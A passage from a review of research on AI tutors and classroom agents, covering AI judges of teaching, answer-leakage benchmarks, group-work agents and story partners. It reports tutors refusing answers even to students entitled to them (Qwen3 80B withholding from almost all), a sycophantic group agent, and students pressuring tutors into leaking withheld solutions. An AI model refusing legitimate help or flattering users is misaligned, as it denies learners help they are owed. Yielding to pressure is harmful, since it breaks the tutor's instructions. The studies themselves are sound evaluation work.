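For example, a judge might rank three lessons A, B, C from best to worst, while the pupils' progress ranks them B, A, C. Two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is one third. A tau of 0 means the judge's ranking gives no information about progress, and a negative tau means the judge tends to prefer the lessons of teachers whose pupils progressed less.

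The models agreed with each other more than with the experts. Models that rated more like the experts did not track pupils' learning correspondingly better, and in many cases their ratings were more negatively related to it. Versions that reasoned at length before rating did no better. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only about 15% of the measured error, so a developer could not reliably solve the problem by switching models or rewording the prompt.

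Hardy and Kim then combined models in two ways. One gave more weight to models that had scored well on tests of teaching knowledge, and the other kept only the ratings on which three models all agreed. Both methods often worsened the relationship between the ratings and learning, especially for ratings of how teachers managed behaviour and dealt with pupils' errors.

Averaging cancels only the mistakes that judges don't share, so the shared ones become a larger part of the combined rating. An invented example shows how this can make a rating worse. Half of the variation in each judge's ratings comes from a taste that all the judges share, and half is individual noise. The shared taste has a correlation of −0.2 with learning. One judge's ratings then have a correlation of

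$$-0.2 \times \sqrt{0.5} \approx -0.14$$

Averaging three judges cuts the noise to a third, so the shared taste now makes up three quarters of the variation, and the correlation becomes

$$-0.2 \times \sqrt{0.75} \approx -0.17$$

The judges' average varies less than any single judge's score, but it is also wrong more consistently, which is a good reason to doubt that three AI judges, as in SafeTutors, are much safer than one.

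Hardy and Kim's evidence has limits. Value-added scores are noisy, and they describe a teacher's whole year, while the AI judges read part of a single lesson. The models had only text, whereas the experts watched the video. The lessons also came from human teachers working with whole classes, and nobody knows whether AI judges misjudge one-to-one tutoring by software in the same way. But using an AI judge as a reward for teaching assumes that its preferences are related to learning, and the best available test counts against that assumption.

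Human judges are also an imperfect standard. For *ExplainRoute* (2026), three teaching assistants on a Java course rated 200 replies by programming tutors. Their combined ratings correlated at 0.57 with an AI judge's, but the teaching assistants showed only fair agreement with one another. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), most educators who compared excerpts without knowing who had written them rated the model above human tutors on several qualities, but teachers can rate a reply highly even if it doesn't help pupils.

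### Students who press for the answer

Many pupils want to finish their homework and will push a tutor that refuses to answer. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) tested whether tutors give in to this pressure, using 240 mathematics word problems, in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*. Every tutor had the solution and was told not to reveal it, and the student tried several kinds of pressure to get it.

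When tested with messages the researchers had written themselves, Llama 3.1 8B gave away the answer in 40% of conversations and Qwen2.5 32B in 46%. Three tutors trained for teaching did worse, at 64% to 75%. One of them, which Zhao and colleagues took from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' experiments, gave away the answer in 75% of conversations. The Qwen2.5 7B model it was trained from had the same rate, although the trained tutor gave away the answer about two turns later.

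This qualifies the encouraging results of those training experiments, in which a penalty greatly reduced leaks. The tutor's restraint apparently depended on having a cooperative student. The simulated student in that training was trying to solve the problem, so the tutor never practised refusing someone who was trying to avoid the work.

The choice of simulated student also affects the benchmark results. When the researchers prompted a model to demand the answer, it often followed the tutor's hints and solved the problem instead. With this student, Qwen2.5 32B leaked the answer in only 4% of conversations. The researchers then trained a more persistent student, and the same tutor leaked the answer in 70% of conversations. A low leakage score may therefore only mean that the simulated student rarely pressed for the answer.

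GPT-5 resisted giving away answers much better than the open models did, though it sometimes gave hints that were almost answers. Simple safeguards also helped. When Qwen2.5 32B had to plan its reply before writing it, or a second model checked the reply for leaks, its leak rate against the persistent student fell from 70% to 3% or 4%. The weaker Qwen2.5 7B still leaked 38% of the time when it planned its replies and 61% when a second model checked them.

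Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, add a criterion for when a tutor should withhold the answer at all. They drew a map of 211 concepts in linear algebra, with arrows from each concept to those that depend on it. For a question $q$, $\text{Req}(q)$ is the set of concepts needed to solve it, including everything that those concepts depend on. If $s$ is the set of concepts that the student has mastered, the tutor may answer directly only when

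$$\text{Req}(q) \subseteq s$$

The right reply to a question can depend on what the student already knows. For instance, a question about inverting a small matrix might require determinants. A student who has mastered determinants and the other prerequisites may only want to check a result, so the tutor should give it. If the student hasn't learned determinants but knows what they build on, the tutor should ask a question about determinants.

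This makes it possible to measure two opposite mistakes. These are the results when the student did not apply pressure:

| Model | Withheld the answer when it should | Gave the answer when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 80B | 99% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 100% |

Qwen3 80B refused to give the answer to almost every student, including those who had nothing left to learn from the question, so a benchmark that measured only leaked answers would rank it above GPT-5. Its refusals didn't reflect any judgement about the student, and they stopped completely when students pressed for the answer. In the harder of the two pressure tests, GPT-5 still withheld the answer 74% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 24% of the time.

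Training for teaching did not reliably help here either. Even without pressure, SocraticLM withheld the answer in only 5% of the cases where it should have. The larger version of EduChat, another model tuned for education, withheld it in 89% of such cases without pressure but in only about 6% under pressure. The two studies show that a tutor's label doesn't reliably predict how it will behave with a determined student. They tested only a few small teaching models, and neither included LearnLM, so they don't show that training for teaching must fail.

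Zhao, Yu and colleagues then made the decision a separate step. Their system compares the concepts a question needs with the student's record before it asks a model to write either an answer or a guiding question. Under the worst pressure, the share of answers that Qwen3 80B rightly withheld rose from 0% to 92%, but the smallest Qwen3 model barely improved. When there was no pressure, all the models answered every student who was entitled to an answer.

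The system had a large advantage because the researchers told it exactly what each simulated student knew. A real tutor has to infer this from a few short messages, and real students half understand things or know an advanced method without its foundations. SHAPE shows what a tutor could do with a good estimate of what a student knows, but not that a tutor can get one.

### When telling is good teaching

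Most of these benchmarks penalize giving an answer, but showing people how to do something is often a good way to teach it. In 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that students who studied worked algebra examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors than students who had spent the time solving problems themselves. A beginner who has no method may spend all their effort searching for one. Later research found that the advantage of studying examples shrinks, and can reverse, as learners gain experience.

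A tutor can sometimes avoid the conflict by working through a similar problem. If the pupil has to calculate 2 × 12, the tutor can demonstrate 3 × 14 without giving away the answer. This is harder when the answer is itself an explanation. The *EduFair-Bench* rubric treats explaining how wind moves sand dunes as leakage if the pupil hasn't yet reasoned it out, but a pupil who has never heard of the process may not know enough to do so.

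SHAPE's rule is open to the same objection. It permits direct answers only for students who have mastered everything the question requires, while research on worked examples suggests that beginners benefit most from seeing a solution. The rule works well for deciding who may skip routine work but could be backwards for teaching beginners, particularly since SHAPE's measure of good teaching gives credit for questions about a missing concept but not for a clear explanation of it.

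Training can carry this measurement bias into a tutor's behaviour. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), a reward that penalised giving answers cut them from 15.5% to 2.2% of the tutor's moves, but also cut explanations from 18.5% to 3.9%. The paper presents the shift from explaining to questioning as progress, which it may be for students who can already answer the questions.

The case for direct explanation supports giving a worked example to a learner who needs one, but it doesn't justify general assistants giving full solutions regardless of the learner. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), models revealed the full solution in 14.2% of their interventions, compared with 5.4% for human helpers. The humans sometimes told a student only that an approach was right or wrong and left the rest to the student, but the models never did this.

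Some direct evidence also favours guidance over explanation. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports that explaining students' errors did not reliably improve learning compared with showing the correct answer. A Socratic tutor that guided students back to the answer after each error did improve learning, and students were less frustrated. These students also spent nearly twice as long practising, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. The finding concerns practice after a mistake and may not apply to students meeting a topic for the first time.

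Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, found that how directly a model helped university students added little to predictions of their exam results once prior achievement and the students' own behaviour in the chats were accounted for. More than 95% of the replies explained or solved the problem, so the study had very few restrained replies for comparison. It is therefore only weak evidence that leakage scores matter less than benchmark designers assume.

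A better benchmark would test whether the help suits the moment. For *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues had experienced mathematics teachers read transcripts of real tutoring and mark points where the tutor faced an important choice. According to the teachers' notes, 738 moments called for making the work more accessible, which could include demonstrating a correct example, and 260 called for demanding more of the student. Models then continued the conversation from each point for three turns.

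When simply told to tutor well, the models often gave more support than the student needed and rarely raised the difficulty. Telling them about the balance between support and difficulty improved their choices substantially, though they relied on a narrow range of teaching moves. Training that rewards helpfulness would be expected to cause the excess support, but the researchers did not test the same models without that training. The benchmark's standard is teachers' opinion of what a student needed, and the simulated students who continued the conversations learned more easily than real students would.

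## Studies of AI agents in pupils' group work

A tutor in a private chat replies whenever the pupil writes. In a group, the pupils mostly talk to each other, so an agent also needs a way to decide whether to speak. Benchmarks for tutors leave this decision out, and the studies of agents in groups that include it are few and short. Researchers have so far tried some designs only on adults.

### How the Jigsaw Interactive Agent chooses its moment

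JIA, the agent from Boulder, supports a jigsaw lesson about sound, moisture and environmental sensors. Each pupil first learns to code and test only one sensor, so a group can finish its task only if every member explains what they learned to the others. The group then answers three questions about what the sensors do and a fourth about real problems they could solve by combining the sensors.

To find out when groups need help, Doherty and colleagues first had experts on collaborative learning play the agent. The experts watched 20 groups over a video link and typed messages under JIA's name. They sent 143 messages, about seven per group, on average nearly three and a half minutes apart. The researchers then coded what the pupils had been doing in the minute before each message and used a statistical analysis to sort the codes into three states. A fourth state covers stretches of good discussion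 in which the experts sent nothing.

| State of the group | What the pupils are doing | Help the system suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Limited interaction | Working separately or drifting off task | Direct them to the task |
| Contributing to a shared problem | Sharing information and talking through answers | Ask a question, or connect the discussion to a larger goal |
| Unproductive perseverance | Stuck, but still asking each other questions | Explain or give direction, or ask a question |
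| Collaboration | Discussing productively | None |

The finished agent transcribes the pupils' speech in ten-second pieces and scores each piece for signs such as negotiation, respect and off-task talk. A decision tree, a set of branching rules learned from the experts' sessions, turns these scores into one of the four states. Single pieces are unreliable, so the system uses the most common state over the last minute. The language model Mistral 7B then writes the message from a prompt containing that state, the recent conversation, the consequences of letting the state continue and the suggested type of help.

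Suppose three pupils have each typed a line about their own sensor and hardly spoken for a minute. The tree would probably detect limited interaction, the prompt would include a suggestion to direct them to the task, and Mistral might generate a request for the pupil with the sound sensor to explain it to the other two. The language model chooses only the words, and Doherty and colleagues wanted learning scientists to be able to inspect everything before that step.

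The rules are easy to inspect but not very accurate. The tree chose the right state for 62% of the test pieces. Doherty and colleagues compare this with 25% for guessing among four states, which makes the result look better than it is. In the original data, 59% of the pieces belonged to the collaboration state, so a system that always chose that state, and therefore never spoke, would have been almost as accurate on pieces with the same mix. The tree was worst at recognising pupils who were contributing to a shared problem. It mistook 89 of those pieces for limited interaction and 77 for unproductive perseverance. In the second case, the system would prompt the model to explain the task to pupils who were already explaining it to each other.

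### No agent, a hidden expert or a reviewed model

The experiment involved 145 pupils aged 12 to 17 in 58 groups of two or three. Twenty-one groups had no agent, 20 had a hidden expert playing JIA, and 17 had the language model, whose messages an expert reviewed before they were sent. Each group came to a university laboratory for one session of about two hours.

The pupils answered survey questions afterwards, and software analysed their talk. These are the main differences that reached statistical significance:

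| Measure | Hidden expert, compared with no agent | Reviewed model, compared with no agent | Reviewed model, compared with hidden expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social loafing (survey) | Less (p = .037) | – | – |
| "I", "me" and similar words | – | Fewer (p < .001) | – |
| Respectful talk | – | More (p = .003) | More (p = .002) |
| Talk that moves thinking forward | – | More (p < .001) | More (p < .001) |
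| "Authentic" language | – | More (p = .023) | More (p = .008) |
| Analytic language | – | – | Less (p = .007) |
| Positive tone | – | – | Less (p = .022) |
| Emotional language | – | – | Less (p = .042) |

Jigsaw lessons are meant to prevent social loafing, or leaving the work to others. Doherty and colleagues write in their abstract that groups with the agent reported less of it. However, only the groups with a hidden expert differed significantly from those with no agent. The groups with the reviewed model did not differ significantly from either. Doherty and colleagues suggest that the experts could see a pupil slumped in a chair and respond at once, while the model could use only speech. The survey found no significant differences in psychological safety, team processes, positive interaction or trust in teammates. Pupils trusted the agent about equally whether an expert or the model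 was behind it.

The language results are hard to interpret, although they look better for the model. If the team tested all of the word-counting software's 100-plus categories at the usual 5% level, about five would show a difference by chance alone, and the paper reports six. The measures of respect and of moving thinking forward come from separate classifiers, whose scores also help JIA's decision tree choose a state, so the same software helped control the agent and measure its effect. The differences on these two measures were around 0.06 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pupils who read the agent's messages aloud would also have added its polite, formal sentences to the transcript.

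The groups may have differed for other reasons too. The 20 hidden-expert sessions appear to be the ones the team used to build JIA, in which case they took place before the reviewed model existed. Doherty and colleagues don't describe random assignment. They also didn't measure learning, which they acknowledge would have been difficult in a single session.

### What the reviewers stopped, and what they let through

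The reviewing expert could accept, change or reject a draft, or ignore it if the message was suitable but the timing was wrong. The published averages work out to about 274 drafts across the 17 groups. Experts sent 107 unchanged and 17 after editing, rejected 94 and ignored 56, so more than half never reached the pupils. Some rejected drafts mentioned light sensors, which weren't part of the lesson, or directed pupils back to written material they didn't have. The most common edit was to shorten the draft.

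A 2026 reanalysis compared the model's messages with experts' messages at 67 matched moments. On average, the two were rated almost equally appropriate (1.23 for the model and 1.22 for the experts). But the model gave more support than the experts did (0.81 against 0.57, p = .008), regardless of what the pupils understood.

Scaffolding must change as pupils' understanding grows, so an agent whose messages are all reasonable can still fail to provide it. An explanation of what a moisture sensor measures suits the task whether a group is lost or close to working it out, but in the second case it replaces an explanation that one of the pupils was about to give. Raters asked only to choose the more appropriate message would have had almost no reason to favour the experts' restraint, so their preference labels would not teach a model to hold back.

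The reanalysis also found that experts wrote more than a third of the messages that pupils received in the reviewed condition, so it is wrong to treat those groups' results as the model's. Combined with the original counts, this share implies that each of these groups received more than nine messages, compared with about seven in the groups with a hidden expert. The number of messages, rather than their source, could explain some of the differences between the two conditions.

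Expert review of the model's drafts clearly protected pupils from false statements about the lesson, but it would be hard to sustain in a classroom. The experts in the experiment watched one group at a time. The model produced about 16 drafts per group, and the timing of the experts' messages suggests that the group activity lasted roughly 25 minutes. A teacher with ten groups would have about 160 drafts to review in that time, or one every nine or ten seconds. JIA is meant to help groups that the teacher has no time for, so a version that needs the teacher's constant attention would defeat its purpose.

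### Whether preference training caused the extra support

The JIA studies can't show whether preference training caused the extra support. It isn't clear that Mistral 7B, the small general model behind JIA, had any such training, and nobody compared it with a model that differed only in that respect.

JIA's design alone could explain the extra support. The tree's inputs describe how pupils are talking and how much, but none estimates what they understand about sensors. An expert who heard a pupil explain the moisture sensor correctly could stay quiet, but JIA had no rule for staying quiet on those grounds. The model received the recent conversation, and a more capable one might have inferred from it what the pupils knew. But the prompt already encouraged intervention by describing what would go wrong if the group's state continued. JIA also sends messages to groups that are sharing information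 well, because the experts often sent encouragement at those moments, but a question or full explanation from the model may give much more help than an expert's "great idea".

Researchers could test fairly easily whether preference training increases support. They could take the same 67 moments and the same prompt, generate messages with one model before and after preference training, and have raters score the support without knowing which version wrote each message. If both versions gave too much support, the prompt or the rules would be the more likely cause. If the preference-trained version gave more, that would be the first evidence in group work that preference training increases support, though establishing harm would still require a study with pupils.

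Training might also be part of the remedy. Doherty and colleagues propose using the reviewers' decisions to train the agent. A draft and the expert's edited version make a natural preference pair for DPO. The ignored drafts record a judgement that silence was better at that moment, which ordinary pairs of messages lack. A few hundred decisions are too few for much training, but they are better informed than verdicts on isolated text because the experts made them while watching a real group.

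### Showing a class its own discussion

The Community Builder, or CoBi, monitors group work without joining the conversation, which avoids the problem of what to say to a group. *The Community Builder (CoBi)* (Breideband, Bush and colleagues, 2023) describes how a class uses it. Pupils first agree on how they want to work together and give examples of being respectful, being equitable, showing commitment to the community and moving the group's thinking forward. They enter these into CoBi and start their group work. A microphone on each table records the talk, and classifiers search for passages that fit the agreements.

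University of Colorado Boulder's *Community Builder (CoBi) AI Partner* page calls these passages "noticings". The system combines them across all the groups, partly to protect pupils' privacy, and displays them as a chart or a growing tree. The teacher can watch the display develop during the lesson, then use it to lead a discussion of how well the class kept to its agreements. The teacher can also reveal the top-ranked passages, so pupils can see what the software counted as, for example, moving thinking forward, and debate whether the software was right.

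CoBi cannot give away an answer or do a pupil's share of the talking, because it doesn't write messages. It can still direct pupils towards a poor proxy for good group work. The 2023 version analysed only three of the four agreements and left out equity. It could analyse only speech, so it would not detect a pupil who sat in silence for the whole lesson, and the class could grow a healthy tree even if one group completely ignored a member. Pupils who want a bigger tree might also learn to say the kinds of sentence the classifiers reward. Breideband and colleagues do not report this, but their system had hardly been used in classrooms then.

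Their only classroom test involved one teacher and 23 pupils. The pupils liked having CoBi listen and prompt reflection. But when they discussed their results, they attributed them to their own behaviour, with comments such as "we need to do better next time", and did not consider that CoBi might have made a mistake. Though small, the test shows that an agent can mislead a group without saying anything. The software misses things in a noisy room, so a class that trusts the display may try to correct a fault it doesn't have. The revealed passages are meant to prevent this, but the test suggests that pupils need a teacher to prompt them to question what they see.

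### A voice at the table

Ravi, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Teachers' Perspectives on Using Conversational AI Agents for Group Collaboration*, made their agent, Phoenix, a member of the group. Its voice comes from a laptop on the table. Phoenix runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to act as a thoughtful peer, build on the group's ideas and keep each turn to about 20 words. The same model separately checks the last eight lines of conversation and lets Phoenix answer only if someone seems to be addressing it.

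The researchers tried Phoenix on teachers before introducing it to pupils. Thirty-three teachers, in groups of three, chatted with it about their favourite fruit, ranked items to save from a sinking ship, and thought up three more items that would help them survive. They then described the experience in surveys and focus groups.

Many teachers found Phoenix too agreeable. One called it "polite but patronizing" and complained that it responded in the same way to stupid arguments and good ones. This resembles sycophancy, and GPT-4.1-mini is a general assistant of the kind that companies tune on human preferences. But the prompt told Phoenix to build on the group's ideas, which may also have made it agreeable. Other teachers complained instead that it stuck to its positions regardless of what they said. The prompt gave Phoenix its own ranking of the items, which may partly explain this. The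 study had no second model or prompt for comparison, so it can't separate these causes.

The same teachers often let Phoenix settle arguments. One group that couldn't decide between a nylon rope, a fishing kit and a shaving mirror asked Phoenix and then changed its priorities. A teacher in another group became more convinced about an item after Phoenix mentioned that sharks were rare. Ravi and colleagues call this miscalibrated trust, because the teachers wanted control over the agent but sometimes deferred to it completely. One teacher said, though, that the group let Phoenix choose an order because the decision didn't matter much, and wouldn't have done so if lives had been at stake.

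An agreeable agent is particularly risky as a tie-breaker. Its support may reflect how the question was phrased, but the group treats it as an independent opinion and stops discussing. The kind of friction that FAAF trains for in simulated groups would help here, because two members who disagree about the mirror have a reason to explain their views to the third. However, Ravi and colleagues collected opinions about the discussions and did not test whether Phoenix's advice improved the rankings.

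The teachers also showed how easily a group can exclude an agent. Phoenix was slow to respond, so some groups carried on without it, and one whispered so that it wouldn't hear. Teachers expected pupils to provoke it for fun, then lose interest. They worried about overreliance and about having to contradict it in front of a class. Several could imagine it giving hints while they were busy with another group, and others preferred to use it to show pupils what AI gets wrong. The teachers came from a professional development programme and were probably more curious about technology than most of their colleagues, who might be less receptive to the agent.

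### Agents that disagree on purpose

If an agreeable agent ends discussions too early, one remedy is to make it disagree. Tanprasert, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with 144 undergraduates in *Exploring Learners' Expectations and Engagement When Collaborating with Constructively Controversial Peer Agents*. The participants were older than school pupils, and each worked with an agent alone, not in a group. The study is still useful because it compares two levels of disagreement from the same model, GPT-4.

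The students had to prepare three arguments for a debate on a question such as whether good intentions excuse bad outcomes. Both agents started with the opposite view to the student's and shared the goal of producing strong arguments. The "unregulated" agent had only this general instruction. The "regulated" agent also had a moderator, a second copy of the model that read the conversation and judged whether there was too little or too much conflict. The moderator told the agent to defend its view if there was too little, and to look for common ground if there was too much. The regulated agent also had an invented background and values, to give it reasons for its opinions. Every student worked with both agents.

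Students exchanged more turns with the regulated agent and seemed to take longer over the task, but their arguments were not stronger. The 77 students whom Tanprasert and colleagues call efficiency-driven produced less varied arguments with the regulated agent. They wanted the agent to supply evidence and follow their lead, and they felt more in control with the unregulated one. The other 67 students, whom they call curiosity-driven, produced arguments of similar quality with either agent, and 56 of them preferred the regulated one. One student said the collaboration felt more balanced.

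The two types are partly a product of the analysis. Tanprasert and colleagues derived them from the students' chats and written feedback, which included comments on the agents they had just used. A student who disliked being contradicted was therefore more likely to be classed as efficiency-driven, so this group's preference for the agent that gave way is unsurprising. The finding that students disagree about what they want from a peer is more reliable.

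Because the students disagreed, a model trained on all their verdicts would learn a compromise between two tastes, or whichever taste was more common. Neither taste reliably matched the agent that led to stronger arguments. The agent that efficiency-driven students preferred was associated with more varied arguments, but these students also asked the agent for arguments and evidence more often than the others did, so some of the variety may have come from GPT-4. The study didn't test what students could argue alone afterwards.

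Half of the students read a description of each agent's behaviour before using it, with mixed effects. Efficiency-driven students who had read the description wrote weaker arguments, mainly because they left likely objections unanswered. Tanprasert and colleagues suggest that these students accepted the agent's contradictions more readily and so felt less need to answer them. A teacher who introduces an agent as a devil's advocate may also have to tell students that its objections still need a reply.

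The moderator judged that almost 99% of the turns with the unregulated agent contained too little conflict. This confirms that the two agents behaved differently, but the moderator was applying the same standard that had shaped the regulated agent, so the judgement is poor evidence that the discussions were too shallow. The study also shows that disagreement can be crude when an agent follows a schedule. Some students had to keep defending a point after they were ready to move on, which does little for a pupil who already has a good reason. One student complained that the agent got sidetracked into criticising their arguments.

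### What each design leaves to pupils and teachers

None of these teams trained its language model on how well a group learned or worked together. Each built its aim into rules, classifiers or a prompt:

| Design | What prompts it to act | What it is built to increase | What pupils do | What teachers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JIA | The state of the group's talk over the last minute | Shared knowledge and progress on the task | Explain their parts and write the answers | Run the lesson; in the experiment, experts reviewed messages |
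| CoBi | Talk that matches the class's agreements | Awareness of good collaboration | Write the agreements, hold the discussion, question the noticings | Lead the reflection |
| Phoenix | A remark addressed to it | The flow of ideas in a discussion | Decide when to ask and whether to listen | Not yet settled |
| Disagreeing agent | The learner's message, with a moderator setting the conflict | Exploration of opposing reasons | Choose a side and write the arguments | Nothing during the task |

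The designs also differ in who can catch a mistake. In JIA's experiment, an expert could delete a message about a light sensor before anyone saw it, but that protection is the part of the design least likely to be kept in an ordinary classroom. Phoenix's mistakes reached the group directly. The teachers in the study laughed at some and ignored others, and one pointed out that castaways might starve before they learned to use a fishing kit. Pupils who know less about the topic would have more trouble recognising such mistakes, and even the teachers deferred to Phoenix when they were unsure. CoBi's mistakes appear in front of the whole class with the teacher present, which is probably the best place for them, provided the teacher asks whether the software was right.

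## Studies of AI story partners

Some AI story systems generate a game-like story in which the learner investigates, makes choices and argues, with a teacher or designer as the author. Others write a story with the learner, turn by turn. Because the learner is also an author in shared writing, an agent can do harm just by supplying too many of the ideas. Developers of both kinds mostly try to improve the story, but a good story can hide how little of the thinking the learner did.

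### Stories that learners move through

NarrativeGenie, the story generator that Nath and colleagues cite, turns a designer's overview into narrative beats, the key events of an interactive story. It arranges them in a partially ordered graph, which fixes the order of two events only where the plot requires it. Suppose a game about sick fish has five beats: hear about the illness, interview a farmer, test the water, examine a fish and name the cause. If only the first and last have fixed places, the other three can happen in any order, so the story has six possible versions. The player's actions help determine which one unfolds.

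Kumaran and colleagues found that NarrativeGenie's narratives were coherent and matched the designer's vision, and that designers could easily produce a game episode with it. The study tested authoring and reported no results on learning. A player could enjoy a coherent mystery about sick fish and still not know why fish need oxygen, so the study is very weak evidence about whether NarrativeGenie helps or harms learners.

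A related tool lets teachers design the story. *SceneCraft*, by Kumaran and Min, describes a pipeline that turns a prompt into an outline, then scenes, then dialogue, and finally a script that a game engine can run. Teachers can edit the prompt, the organisation of the scenes, their locations and characters, the prompts that generate dialogue, and the dialogue itself. The system doesn't build curriculum goals into the story automatically, so the teacher has to add them. *Generative AI Unlocks the Power of Interactive Storytelling*, by Roschelle, Bansal and colleagues, presents SceneCraft as a source of lesson starters lasting 7 to 10 minutes. The teacher checks the plot and dialogue before the lesson, which is much more practical than reviewing JIA's messages while several groups are working. *SCENECRAFT*, by Kumaran, Rowe and colleagues, evaluates an earlier version and again focuses on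 the scenes, assessing how creative and adaptable they were and how well they followed the author's instructions.

SceneCraft comes from the EngageAI Institute, a research centre funded by the US National Science Foundation. The institute also builds longer science stories for middle schools, and *How AI-Enabled Narrative Learning Engages Middle School Students in Science*, by Cassell, Kim and colleagues, describes three of them. In EcoJourneys, groups of pupils find out why tilapia are falling ill on an island, while a language model analyses their chat, offers the group help and gives feedback on their scientific arguments. In Crystal Island, the pupil plays a disease investigator and the plot adapts to their progress. Characters may suggest what to do next, or move to where the pupil will notice that they have information. In SciStory: Pollinators, pupils advise a mayor on whether an empty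 lot should become a garden or a car park, and some characters use a language model to answer open questions and assess the pupils' written arguments.

A character who approaches a stuck pupil with the missing clue keeps the plot moving, but may do the investigating for the pupil. Finding out which happens more often would require measuring learning. Roschelle and colleagues write that the institute's classroom studies include such measurements, but neither they nor Cassell and colleagues give figures.

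Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) did report learning in a controlled experiment on a similar design. Their 50 participants used a science app with a story inspired by Chinese mythology. A language model produced a fictional character's lines for some participants, while the others saw lines the developers had written in advance. Both groups learned, so the language model evidently wasn't necessary for learning, though the participants who had it wrote more relevant answers. Both versions included the story, so the experiment can't show how much the story helped.

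### Stopping the story to ask a question

StoryMate is a tablet app that reads picture books aloud to a child and pauses to talk about them. It uses GPT-4 with a prompt that contains the child's age, interests and earlier answers. For some questions, the software also retrieves a matching item from a collection of school science knowledge, and GPT-4 leads the child towards it with questions and hints. The app is designed to encourage the child after each answer.

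Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing LLM-Empowered Personalized Story-Reading and Interaction for Children*, tested a story-reading app with 12 children, 14 parents and 13 education experts, whom they recruited through their own social networks. Each session with the app lasted about 15 to 20 minutes. Eleven of the children liked it and wanted it as a reading companion, and nine used it without difficulty. A six-year-old girl compared the experience to "taking 100 Math questions".

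On a page about a beach, StoryMate asked what sunset light would do to the body of an animal the child liked. An eight-year-old answered that the body would turn other colours, like red, and a five-year-old thought the dinosaurs would probably feel warm and cosy. Chen and colleagues argue that because language models often take such answers too literally, the guided conversation shifted attention towards understanding the story or learning a fact, and could sideline the child's curiosity and imagination. The experts had told them that children can be "smarter" than the models because they think in unconventional ways. The argument about sidelining is the researchers' own, based on these remarks and on watching the children.

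Chen and colleagues' main example, the answer about turning red, is less fanciful than they suggest, because sunset light is reddish and even a literal-minded science teacher could accept the answer. The dinosaur answer is a better example, since a cosy dinosaur has no obvious place in a conversation about light and colour. The researchers didn't measure curiosity or imagination, and no children read with a different partner for comparison.

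The cause they propose is still plausible, and it doesn't depend on preference training. A prompt that makes a science concept the goal can lead the model to judge each answer by whether it moves towards that concept. Parents are partly responsible for that goal. In interviews before the app was built, parents complained that reading tools steered children towards correct answers. But when they saw StoryMate, many welcomed the extra knowledge, while a few parents and experts wanted young children to have only the story.

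### Making the child the main decision-maker

*Tinker Tales* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives children more control. It has a board with four stages (start, journey, climax and end) and toys with chips that a phone can read. The child says what kind of story to make and picks the characters. At each stage, the child chooses a place, an item and an emotion from seven of each, which gives 343 possible combinations. The agent drafts a passage from these choices, asks the child about it aloud, and rewrites it to include the answers.

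Ten children aged 6 to 8 used the system at home in two sessions. In one session, the agent asked specific questions about events, causes and feelings. In the other, it only invited the child to add something.

| Type of question | Example | Answers that added to the story |
|---|---|---|
| Events | What else might they do at the river? | 90% |
| Causes | Why did they decide to follow the map? | 100% |
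| Feelings | How do they feel about each other? | 62% |
| General invitation | Would you like to add something? | 37% |

Each percentage is based on only about 20 to 40 answers. The wording also explains part of the difference, because a child can answer the general invitation with "no", while a question about why the characters followed a map is hard to answer without giving a reason. Even so, the result complicates the worry about StoryMate. Children offered more ideas here in response to specific questions, probably because there was no correct answer and their answers changed the story.

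When a child did add something in answer to the agent's follow-up questions, the rewritten passage included all the key changes in 90% of cases and some of them in the rest. These figures are limited evidence of authorship because they don't cover the ideas children proposed at the start of a session, some of which never made it into the later story.

The measure also doesn't count what the agent added. One child chose a cave, a lantern and the emotion "scared", and the agent's draft put a huge sleeping dragon in the cave. Asked what might happen next, the child said that the rabbit would scream and wake the dragon, and that the bear would want to be friends with it. The agent's new version included both ideas, and the child had supplied the best turn in the scene. But the agent also gave the bear a gentle voice and added something close to a moral, a remark that the bear's courage gave the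 others hope. On average, the agent spoke about 32 words per turn, compared with 15 for the children.

To keep control of a story, a child also has to object when the agent gets something wrong. One child using Tinker Tales told the agent, "I didn't say soda", after soda appeared in the plot. In *I Said Knight, Not Night!*, Li, Thomas and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 71 children aged 4 to 8 to make up stories with either a person or GPT-4 speaking through a smart speaker. They counted 105 breakdowns in conversation with the AI and 45 attempts by children to repair them, compared with 74 breakdowns and 58 attempts with a person.

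In nine of the 45 repairs with the AI, the child went along with the mistake, which never happened with a person. One child said "perhaps", which the AI misheard as "a hat". It asked what colour the hat was, and the child smiled awkwardly and answered "yellow". The hat became part of the story, and in a transcript its colour would look like the child's own idea. About two thirds of the breakdowns with the AI came from unclear or misheard speech, so better speech recognition might prevent many of them, but it wouldn't necessarily make children more willing to correct the mistakes that remain.

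### Who leads when adults write with a model

If agents tend to take over stories, they should introduce most of the new ideas while their human partners follow. Fundal and Bizzoni (2026), in *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, measured this in 87 stories. The writers were adults from a Danish university setting, aged 24 on average. Each took ten turns of about 25 to 30 words, alternating with one of four language models.

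To measure how new a turn was, the researchers used another language model to calculate how hard its words were to predict, first with the story so far and then without it:

$$\text{novelty} = \bar{s}(\text{turn} \mid \text{story so far}) - \bar{s}(\text{turn} \mid \text{no context})$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average surprise per token, in bits. Context usually makes a turn easier to predict, so novelty is normally negative, and a value closer to zero means the turn depended less on what came before. People averaged −1.42 and the models −2.08. The models mostly elaborated on what people had introduced. In a similar calculation, knowing the person's turn made the model's next turn about 1.03 bits per token easier to predict, compared with only 0.68 bits for the person's next turn given the model's.

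This is decent evidence against the simplest version of the fear, at least for adults. It doesn't prove that people had creative control, because someone who loses track of the story or ignores the model also scores high on novelty. The study also had no pairs of human writers for comparison, so it is unclear how evenly two people would have shared the lead.

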